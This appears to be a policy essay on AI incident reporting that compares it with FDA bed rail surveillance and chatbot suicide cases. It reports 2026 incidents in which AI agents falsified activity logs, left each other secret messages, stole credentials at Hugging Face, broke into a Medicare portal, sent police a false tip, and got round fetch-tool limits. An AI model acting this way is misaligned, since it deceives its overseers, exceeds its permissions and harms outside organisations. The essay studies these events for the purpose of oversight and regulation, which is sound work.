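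An investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. At Hugging Face, they took over a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI also said it had learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

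Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left only the deception category, and Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were unsure about each part of it.

Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task, because no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding about the falsified logs, which makes deception much easier to argue, appeared in late August, after the article and Snow's testimony. The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to bring out hacking skills on a set task, apparently not an attack on a real company. Arnold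 and Llerena therefore thought the condition about tests was arguably met. The hardest question was whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. They doubted it, because the damage was small and most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk to some extent.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this breach involved both. But the law also requires a link to mass casualties or enormous losses, and the theft of test answers is only weak evidence of such a link. The state's reading is defensible, though later evidence makes it weaker than it was in August.

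The bigger problem is that a developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has grown before it knows if it has to report. Officials would need the report to judge either question. Arnold and Llerena make this their main criticism of the state laws. Under the device rule, a nursing home that finds a resident dead against a bed rail reports that the rail may have played a part, and the investigation comes afterwards. If the rule worked like the state laws, the home would first have to establish that the rail made deaths in other beds more likely.

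Even a compulsory report would not have explained much. Arnold and Llerena would want to know, among other things, how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. SB 53's form does not require any of this information. The office defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

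OpenAI notified the EU, but whether it had to is disputed. The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act apply to models that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, argues on this ground that OpenAI had no duty to report, noting that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

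Notifying the Commission allowed it to ask for more information. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and by mid-October it had sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. California had no report to start from, although its Attorney General has opened an investigation.

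GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research group, also finds the European arrangement lacking, because the EU does not require an independent investigation and developers do not routinely have to share what they learn with one another. METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. Their investigation covered 18 days from 26 June, and at OpenAI's request they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. The FDA does not have to negotiate with a bed maker in this way, because the regulation requires the maker to evaluate the cause of a death.

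### What a developer can see

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and outside researchers found the hijacked wiki. In both cases, a reporting duty that fell only on the developer depended on a company that had missed what was happening. Bed makers were in a similar position in the 1980s, when hospitals rarely reported device problems.

A developer that runs its own model can watch it far more closely than a bed maker can watch a bed, so the comparison is inexact. Developers use automatic filters to check a model's inputs and outputs, and they can search their logs later. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in a running service. Injuries to the public are harder to detect, so monitors probably miss a larger share of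 them. The summary that made the tenant lose a flat would look ordinary in the developer's logs. If the housing office ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would have no logs to search.

The harmed organisation may be unable to identify the AI product involved, whereas a nurse can usually read the maker's name on a hospital bed. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events over five days and still could not tell which model was attacking it. Its chief executive suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but only OpenAI could confirm it. This is why GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace agents to the companies that run them. Without them, victims required to report an incident would often be unable to name the product.

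Older laws require victims to report some AI incidents. HSF Kramer explains that under British and EU data protection law, a personal data breach is still reportable when there is no human attacker. But the report goes to a data protection regulator and describes the leaked data, so it may include little about the model's behaviour.

### Arguments over a wider duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out much of the reasoning behind SB 53. Governor Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier, stricter AI safety bill. The report's central claim about incidents is that regulators cannot list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might do. If the law defines reportable events by their outcome, such as loss of life, damaged property or lost money, officials can learn of hazards nobody predicted. Collected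 reports can also reveal a weakness that several companies' systems share. The report recommends mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users.

It also recommends starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later, because past systems with broad criteria produced more reports than anyone could use. SB 53 starts with a narrow set. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, but widening the definition would take a new law. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials should have some limited power to change the definition themselves, since the events worth reporting will change as the technology does.

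Dixon and Frase (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already proposed something broader in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Drawing on incident reporting systems in other fields, they proposed a federal framework that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Their follow-up, *AI Incidents* (2025), specified what a mandatory report should contain: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding circumstances. All three channels would use the same elements, so that a citizen's complaint and a developer's report about the same event could be matched. Dixon and Frase count near misses as incidents.

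Since the Hugging Face breach, the most specific proposals have come from GovAI and from Arnold and Llerena. Both want the law to cover models that a company is still testing or using only internally. GovAI also proposes independent investigations of the most serious incidents, rules on which data a developer must keep, and checks that the developer has made its repairs. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government and the public can learn about risk from an event, so an unexpected security failure would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

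These proposals would greatly extend the developer's duty to report, but under the California study's proposal, reporting would remain voluntary for organisations that use AI. The record on hospital beds suggests that few would report. It also gives little reason to think that a legal duty alone would solve the problem, since facilities sent in far fewer reports than expected after the 1990 Act. An AI regulator could instead train a sample of hospitals, banks and public offices to report, as the FDA does through its MedSun network. This would cost less than a duty on every user and might produce better reports, but none of the laws described here provides for it.

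The objections to wider reporting duties are partly about cost. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA's mandatory cyber-incident reporting programme will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. In Europe, A&O Shearman warns that one event can fall under several reporting laws at once and that companies may tire of reporting. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* calls the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems extensive and the deadlines short. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for restraint on the grounds that disclosure and incident reports leave companies free to experiment, and that lawmakers can write better rules once they have evidence.

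Too many reports can also bury the useful ones, and reports that facilities weren't required to send burdened the FDA's reviewers. That supports a clear definition, but it doesn't have to be as narrow as California's. Reports also don't all have to be long or immediate. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice while a company is still dealing with an incident, a full account afterwards, and periodic reports for less urgent matters.

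Confidentiality is a harder problem. A full account of how agents escaped from a sandbox could expose trade secrets and might help someone else's agents do the same. SB 53 therefore keeps the reports secret, but this prevents other developers and outside experts from learning from them. Arnold and Llerena point out that some of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, who had only the public facts. Arnold and Llerena would protect companies' secrets but let officials publish what others need to defend themselves.

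Companies also have reason to worry about lawsuits. Hoefer explains that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The Commission's assurance that a report admits no wrongdoing is only partly reassuring, because Latham & Watkins warns that companies may also face civil claims from users. The device rules offer similar protection, but hospital staff in the 1990s were still afraid to report.

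GovAI therefore proposes trying out "safe harbours", which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Another option comes from aviation, where pilots and others send confidential safety reports to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, so the people who read the reports are not the ones who impose penalties. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, also treat the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a main design decision. California partly separates the two roles. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General brings the cases, but the law allows the office to pass reports on to other state agencies.

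## How the FDA recognised a pattern in incomplete reports

The FDA's first reports of patients trapped in hospital beds date from 1985, but the agency recognised a common hazard only in 1995. In *FDA Bed Safety Guidance*, Braun interviews Larry Kessler, who ran the agency's device surveillance from 1995 to 2001. Kessler said that staff noticed a pattern of deaths and injuries in beds, went back through the reports, and concluded that most of these events were preventable. The FDA (1995) told hospitals and nursing homes in a bulletin that its staff routinely analysed the databases for trends and had seen a gradual increase in deaths involving side rails.

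### Ten years of scattered reports

The FDA appears to have received few reports of bed rail entrapment in the late 1980s. When it issued its alert in August 1995, it knew of 102 entrapments since January 1990. A later search of the same files back to 1985 found 111. Unless the two counts followed different rules, there were at most nine reports from the first five years, when only manufacturers had to report. An analyst who read about two deaths months apart, in beds from different companies, had little reason to connect them.

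The number of reports then grew quickly. Lecture slides on the later search, hosted by the University of Pittsburgh, show that 97 of the 111 reports gave a date and that 78 of those events happened after 1 January 1992. That works out at about three a year before 1992 and 21 a year afterwards. A legal requirement for hospitals and nursing homes to report had taken effect only weeks before that date, so the increase the FDA noticed was probably due largely to more reporting. The agency was right that rails were killing people, but the trend was weak evidence that deaths were rising.

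Others had already noticed the problem. The FDA alert cites a 1990 article in a health-service journal, *Beds and Side Rails: How Safe are They?*, and a January 1994 publication on side rails from Britain's Department of Health. Canada's regulator warned hospitals 13 days before the FDA did, based on several reports and only four deaths. Health Canada's *Hazard with Hospital Bed Split Side Rails* (1995) describes four very similar cases. Each patient was caught between the two halves of a split rail, often by the chest, and at least three of them were confused or agitated.

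The Canadians knew of only two similar cases in the United States between 1990 and 1994, one of them fatal. An American analyst who looked only at split rails would have had very few cases to work from, even with dozens of other bed deaths in the files. The FDA found its pattern by grouping every way a patient could be caught around a rail. The Canadians were able to warn of a narrower hazard after far fewer deaths because the accounts were so alike.

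### Why a single hospital could not see it

The broadcaster Maine Public reported in June 2006 that 35 deaths had come to the FDA's notice in the previous year and a half. Even if all 35 had occurred in a single year, the FDA's figure of about 2.5 million hospital and nursing home beds would give a rate of

35 ÷ 2,500,000 = 14 deaths per million beds a year.

A hospital with 200 beds would then expect 200 × 14 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0028 deaths a year, or about one every 360 years. If the deaths were spread over the full 18 months, it would expect about one every 540 years.

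Bed rail deaths are under-reported, so they happen more often than the FDA's reports show, but still too rarely for one hospital to notice a pattern. If ten people died for every death reported to the FDA, the hospital would still see one only about every 36 years, and few of the staff who dealt with the first would be there for the second. Even a nursing home full of frail residents, where the rate is higher than average, could easily go decades without a bed rail death.

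Larger organisations were better placed to notice the pattern. On the same figures, a nursing home chain with 20,000 beds would have had about one death every three and a half years, and a company that had made a tenth of the country's beds would have had three or four a year. A large manufacturer could therefore have recognised the pattern before the FDA if it had heard about the deaths, but in the 1980s manufacturers often did not. It would also have known only about deaths involving its own beds.

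The editor of the FDA's bulletin used the alert to persuade facilities that their reports mattered. The editor wrote that events which seem "random or unusual in a single institution" often turn out to be public health problems once a central database brings them together.

### What the reports contained

The 111 cases come from the FDA's study of its files. Todd, Ruhl and Gross (1997), in *Injury and death associated with hospital bed side-rails*, searched the database for events involving hospital beds between January 1985 and August 1995 and picked out the entrapments. Sixty-five per cent were associated with a death and 23 per cent with an injury. The Pittsburgh slides list 72 deaths, 26 injuries, and 13 patients who escaped harm because staff intervened.

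According to another of the University of Pittsburgh slides, the researchers counted a case if the patient was found caught, trapped, entangled or strangled by a rail while in bed. They left out cases in which a cloth restraint was responsible or was even mentioned in the report. This will have excluded some deaths in which the rail also played a part, but it meant restraints could not explain the remaining cases.

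Many of the reports lacked basic facts.

| Detail | Reports that gave it | What they showed |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 97 of 111 | 78 after 1 January 1992 |
| Part of the body caught | 83 of 111 | Head or neck in 56 |
| Cause of death | 38 of 72 deaths | Asphyxiation, strangulation or suffocation in 32 |
| Patient's weight | Few | Mostly under 150 pounds (68 kg) |

The other six deaths with a recorded cause were from cardiac arrest, abnormal heart rhythms and pneumonia. In 37 of the 111 cases, the patient was known to be confused or restless at the time or had a diagnosis of cognitive impairment, according to the University of Pittsburgh slides. The true number is probably higher, since the people writing the reports could have left this out.

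Todd and colleagues concluded that old age, being female, low body weight and cognitive impairment "may be associated with increased risk". They were right to be cautious, because their search found only people who had been trapped, and many elderly women with dementia in nursing homes are never trapped. A researcher would need to compare trapped patients with patients in similar beds who were not, to measure how much each factor raises the risk. The physical explanation is still persuasive, since a small head fits into a gap that would stop a larger one.

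### The alert and the reports that followed

On 23 August 1995 the FDA mailed its alert to more than 94,000 hospitals, nursing homes, hospices, nursing associations and home healthcare agencies. The alert listed four places where patients had become trapped: through the bars of a rail, between the halves of a split rail, between the rail and the mattress, and between the headboard or footboard, the rail and the mattress. All the deaths involved the head, neck or chest.

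The FDA advised staff to inspect every bed for dangerous gaps as part of regular maintenance and to make sure that replacement mattresses and rails suited the frame. It suggested covering open spaces with protective barriers for confused or restless patients. The alert did not single out any manufacturer, and the FDA acknowledged that incidents were few compared with the number of patients who used hospital beds. The agency asked for more reports, including from people not legally required to send them.

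More reports duly came. The dated cases in the 1997 study and the running totals in the FDA's 2006 guidance allow a rough comparison.

| Period | Reports | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 to December 1991 | 19 | 3 |
| January 1992 to August 1995 | 78 | 21 |
| September 1995 to March 2000 | 279 | 61 |
| April 2000 to December 2005 | 301 | 52 |

The first two rows omit 14 undated reports, and the later totals may include types of cases that the 1997 study excluded. Neither problem is large enough to explain the near tripling after the alert.

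In its answers to common questions, the FDA said the increase "suggested we had tapped into an important health issue". The issue was important, but the increase is poor evidence of that, because publicity about almost any hazard brings in reports, an effect drug safety specialists call stimulated reporting. A nurse who finds a resident dead against the rail may at first think of a fall or heart failure, but one who has read the alert has a name for what happened, a drawing to compare it with, and an instruction to tell the facility's contact person.

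The threat of enforcement was also growing. In May 1995, FDA inspectors had begun visiting selected hospitals and nursing homes to check whether they were reporting as the law required. A rule on civil penalties took effect on 28 August, five days after the alert, with fines of up to $15,000 for a violation and $1 million for all the violations in one case. The agency said it expected to fine few facilities. The detailed reporting regulation followed in July 1996. Each of these changes could have raised the count, and their effects cannot be separated from the alert's in the totals.

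The possibility that beds suddenly became much more dangerous is easier to rule out. The FDA heard of about 12 deaths a year between January 1990 and June 1995, and about 33 a year between the alert and the end of 2005. Hospital beds last 15 to 20 years, as the accident investigator Mark Bruley told Braun, so most beds in use just after the alert had also been in use just before it. If those beds were equally dangerous before and after the alert, the FDA had previously heard of little more than a third of the deaths, even assuming it heard of all of them afterwards.

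Patients were unhurt in 12 per cent of cases up to August 1995 and in 25 per cent of later cases. This fits the idea that staff had begun to report close calls that they would once have put right and forgotten. It also makes the total number of reports a poor measure of safety, since a hospital that takes the alert seriously may send in more reports even as harm to its patients falls. The fall in reports after 2006 is just as hard to interpret.

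### What the counts could not show

In a footnote to the 2006 guidance, the FDA acknowledged under-reporting and the lack of a denominator, the same weaknesses it notes in MAUDE, and added that many accounts were incomplete or unverified. All three problems affect the figure of 14 deaths per million beds. The figure shows how rarely a hospital would hear of a death, but it does not measure a frail patient's risk of dying behind rails.

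The thin descriptions made it hard to work out where patients had been caught. Most reports of entrapment beside or beneath the rail gave the location only as "between the rail and the mattress", which could mean any of three different gaps. Many others placed the patient between the rail and the "frame", and reviewers could not tell whether this meant the frame itself, the platform under the mattress or the hardware that held the rail on. The reports also contained little information about the condition of the bed and mattress.

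In the guidance, the FDA therefore asked for more detail in future reports:

- the exact place where the patient was caught and the size of the gap;
- the part of the body and, if possible, its measurements;
- the type of rail, how many were up and how high they were;
- which sections of the bed were raised and by how much;
- the type and height of the mattress, and how far the rail rose above it.

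A nurse could record most of this in a few minutes with a tape measure, but only before anyone moved the bed.

Although the reports were incomplete, the FDA argued that they could indicate which places on a bed were dangerous and which parts of the body were at risk. This is reasonable, because there were enough accounts to see the same few positions recur, and careless or mistaken reports are unlikely to agree on the head and neck by chance. Learning how often people die this way requires a nearly complete count, which the reports were far from providing. They could also mislead about the relative importance of different gaps in the bed if some kinds of death, such as those at home, were rarely reported to the agency.

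Death certificates usually contain even less detail. In a memo, CPSC staff counted 155 deaths involving portable rails between January 2003 and September 2012. For 98 of them, the agency had death certificates with limited information on what had happened. It learned of other cases from coroners, newspaper cuttings, its hotline and companies. These sources can reveal deaths that a reporting system misses, but they would seldom help an engineer decide which gap to close.

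### The falls that nobody reports

The FDA's files also cover the harm from bed rails but not the benefit. The law may require a report when a rail traps a patient, but there is nothing to report when a rail stops a patient from rolling onto the floor. Ward staff see falls regularly and may never see an entrapment, so they may well regard rails as protection however many deaths the FDA has on file.

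The clinical evidence on this balance is mixed. A 1999 study by Hanger and colleagues, summarised in Relias Media's *Bedrails don’t prevent falls*, compared falls before and after a hospital adopted a policy of using fewer rails. Patients fell about as often afterwards, but fewer were seriously hurt, mainly because there were fewer head injuries. One plausible reason is that a patient who climbs over a rail falls further than one who rolls off the mattress.

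*The cost of reducing bed side rail use*, a summary for clinicians, reports a more striking result from a study in nursing homes. Staff cut the use of restrictive rails by 51 per cent, the rate of falls from bed dropped by nearly half, and serious injuries fell from nine to five. With numbers that small, a few chance events could account for the change in injuries. Other things can also change during a before-and-after study. Staff who are trying to manage without rails, for example, may pay closer attention to their patients in other ways.

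Healey, Oliver and colleagues (2008) reviewed the research in *The effect of bedrails on falls and injury* and came to a view more favourable to rails. The details below come from a summary by the Center for Health Design (2015). The reviewers examined 472 papers published from 1980 to 2007, and 24 met their criteria. In three studies of efforts to reduce the use of rails, falls or repeated falls increased significantly. In a fourth, falls decreased among patients whose rails were removed, but those patients were still more likely to fall than patients who kept their rails. Another study found that patients with raised rails were less likely to fall, and a survey of past falls found fewer injuries, including head injuries, when the rails had been up.

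Healey and colleagues concluded that rails do not increase the risk of falls or of injury from falls, and that serious direct injuries usually come from outdated designs and incorrect assembly. But they found no randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a rail. Without one, it is hard to know whether a patient fell because the rail was down or whether staff had left it down for a patient who was already walking about. Most of the studies also relied on reports by ward staff, so they had the same missing details and under-reporting as the FDA's files.

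Four years later, *Interventions designed to prevent healthcare bed-related injuries in patients* (Anderson, Boshier and Hanna, 2012) still described the effectiveness of rails as uncertain. The evidence does not justify putting rails on every bed or removing them all. The FDA's 1995 advice did not depend on settling the matter, because closing a dangerous gap removes much of the risk of entrapment and keeps whatever protection the rail gives against falls.

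In a letter replying to Healey and colleagues, the geriatrician Shaun O'Keeffe doubted that hospitals should rely on better-fitting equipment. He noted that some critics thought the standards for gaps were too lax, and that checking a bed properly meant using a special tool with a set force. He thought it would be much easier to keep beds as low as possible and avoid rails for anyone who might try to climb out.

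## Whether reports would reveal a pattern in AI harms

A nurse who found a patient dead between a mattress and a bed rail could see the harm and its likely cause, but nobody had recorded how many frail people slept in beds with rails that night. A company that runs an AI chatbot usually has the opposite problem. It can log every conversation, but if a user dies the next day, it sees only that the messages stopped, as they would if the user had lost interest.

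Large developers also handle enough conversations to encounter rare harms often. Suppose a kind of harm occurs once in every million conversations. An office that has 50,000 chatbot conversations a year would see it about once in 20 years. A developer that handles a billion conversations a year would have about 1,000 cases in its logs each year. Whether it could find them would depend on how much of the harm is visible in the conversation.

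### Chatbots and people in crisis

The people most like frail patients in hospital beds are probably those who talk to a chatbot at length during a mental health crisis. A chatbot, like a bed rail, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to a few. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes news stories from 2024 onwards about people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. In an October 2025 survey cited in the paper, 35 per cent of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder.

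In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by that December, so the same share would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. Mengesha and colleagues still relied on this estimate in 2026, and by May of that year Google had published no such figure for its chatbot, Gemini. The estimate covers people in distress for any reason, so it does not show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed.

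The best-known deaths linked to chatbots became public largely because families sued. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot that plays fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died in Florida in February 2024. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones, so no court will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

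Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son that April. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the Raines' figure is right, OpenAI had far more warning in its own records than any bed maker had before a death.

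### Why the cause is disputed

Much of the evidence against the chatbots comes from transcripts of their conversations, which preserve the order of events, as did the ceiling camera that happened to film one man's death in a hospital bed. Mengesha and colleagues note that character chatbots are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users instead of challenging them, and that models can behave worse as a conversation gets longer.

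OpenAI's tests of its models in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm also suggest that many of the older replies were bad. From the published results, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired reply about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, and about 8 per cent from October 2025. So for well over a year, vulnerable people were using a model that often failed to meet the standard OpenAI later applied.

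On the other side, people who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because they are suicidal. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots had about 243 million weekly users in the United States in December 2025, although this may count people who use several chatbots more than once. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbot users died at the same rate and chatbots had no effect at all, the expected number of deaths among them would be

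243,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 34,000 a year.

Some of these people would have discussed their despair with a chatbot, and their families would find alarming transcripts. A collection of such transcripts cannot by itself show that chatbots cause deaths.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to rule out a serious effect. If chatbots raised the number of suicides among their users by 1 per cent, about 340 more people would die each year, compared with 531 bed deaths reported to the FDA over 28 years. Yet the national total of suicides often changes by more than 340 from one year to the next.

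Chatbots may also prevent some deaths by persuading people to get help or by keeping them company through a bad night. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis would have to subtract any harm AI prevents. Incident reports would leave out these cases, because nobody reports a suicide that a chatbot helped prevent, just as nobody reports a fall that a bed rail stopped.

An engineer can re-enact a bed rail entrapment with a cone and a cylinder, but no comparable test can show that a chatbot's reply changed someone's decision. Researchers would need to compare groups of people, such as ChatGPT users who discussed suicide before and after its default model changed in August and October 2025. If the earlier replies were contributing to deaths, deaths among such users should have fallen after the changes, other things being equal. OpenAI has the dates and the conversations, but somebody would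 have to match its accounts to death records, and few users would expect a company or a government to do that.

### How long developers took to notice

When an AI agent does something improper on another organisation's website, the developer's logs can record the act, so it should be easier to detect than a death at home. Detection still took weeks or months in the following cases from 2026.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Organisation told | Public knew |
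|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa forms on a State Department site (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | By 9 October | October |

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. An internal OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training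 runs".

OpenAI then took 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. So 83 days passed between the breach and the email, and finding the problem took up to 54 of them. Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

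Anthropic took longer to discover the false tip in Philadelphia, but was quicker to notify the police once it had. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model was running a test on randomly selected websites when it reached one that collects information about unsolved killings. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a local television station in dating the tip to 18 July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police complained of a two-month delay, but these dates put it at 81 days.

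The visa applications show why slow detection matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a model filed one application in May and 19 more in August, and that officials had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered. If Anthropic had noticed the May application and changed the test, it could probably have prevented the other 19. Miles and Parker would have called the May application a "rehearsal incident".

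In all three cases, the developer discovered the incident. The police had the false tip for nearly 12 weeks and apparently did not know that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had also disclosed several more serious intrusions in July. In one, its model published a software package that was live for about an hour and was installed on 15 real systems. None of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face looks like an exception because it noticed its intruders unaided.

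Logs gave these companies an advantage that the FDA never had, because they could go back and look for events they had missed. Nobody in 1995 could measure the gap in a bed where someone had died in 1988. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company sorts its cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
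- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

The FDA took ten years to make this sort of grouping for beds. Anthropic made one within months, but for events that left clear traces in its own systems. Anthropic also withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. This makes it harder for another developer to check for the same problem.

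Other cases took as long to come out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months later. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, had already described a new process the company was introducing for reporting safety problems internally. The published delays probably understate the true ones, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet.

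### Collections built from news stories

People outside the AI companies who study AI harms mostly rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Volunteers submit news articles, academic papers, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what to include. Most contributors send in a story they have come across. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people.

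The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news a month later may appear as a new event.

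Some entries do not describe accidents. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) gathers articles about a government order. The monitor labels the event a hazard because people might misuse the models, although nobody had reported direct harm. An analyst counting how often AI systems hurt people would first have to remove entries like this one.

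A harm enters either database only if somebody detects it, recognises that AI was involved, records it, and passes the record to someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition. If half the cases reaching each of these six stages got through, only one in 64 would end up in the database. The case of the tenant who lost a flat because of a bad summary would probably drop out at the second stage, as Frances Flynn's death nearly did.

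Mengesha and colleagues describe which cases are likely to be recorded. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American customer may go viral, and a regulator will investigate a fatal crash involving a driverless car. Slow or diffuse harms, and harms to people in poorer or non-English-speaking places, are much less likely to be recorded. The press also favours novelty. The first death linked to a chatbot is major news, but the fiftieth may not be, so a count based on press reports could level off while deaths continue to rise.

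### What a raw count mixes together

Mengesha and colleagues list four problems with simply counting incidents:

- Incidents are complex and analysts have no standard way to define them, so their counts are hard to compare.
- The count may rise because AI systems have become more harmful or because more people use them.
- Analysts may treat missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.
- Reporting habits and other uncertainties strongly affect the totals.

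The researchers ran into several of these problems when they searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of users in distress and the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

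Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a model that fails in the same way for many people has caused one incident or many, which nobody has settled. With bed rails, each entrapment was clearly a separate event. But if a faulty update makes a model give the same dangerous advice to 5,000 people in an afternoon, an engineer might count one incident while a doctor might count 5,000.

To avoid vague counts, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure (the opportunity for harm) separately. If the evidence is so poor that the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. This deals with the third problem, because the analyst has to say "unknown" where a database would show nothing.

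Suppose people report 100 incidents in a year with 10 million conversations, and 200 the next year, when there are 30 million. Incidents have doubled, but because use has tripled, the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 to about 6.7 per million conversations. The researchers call this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per use "mitigating". They acknowledge that the label can mislead, since twice as many people were harmed.

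The result also depends on people reporting the same share of incidents in both years. If they reported one in 10 in the first year and one in 20 in the second, the true numbers would be 1,000 and 4,000. The rate would then have risen by a third, from 100 to about 133 incidents per million conversations.

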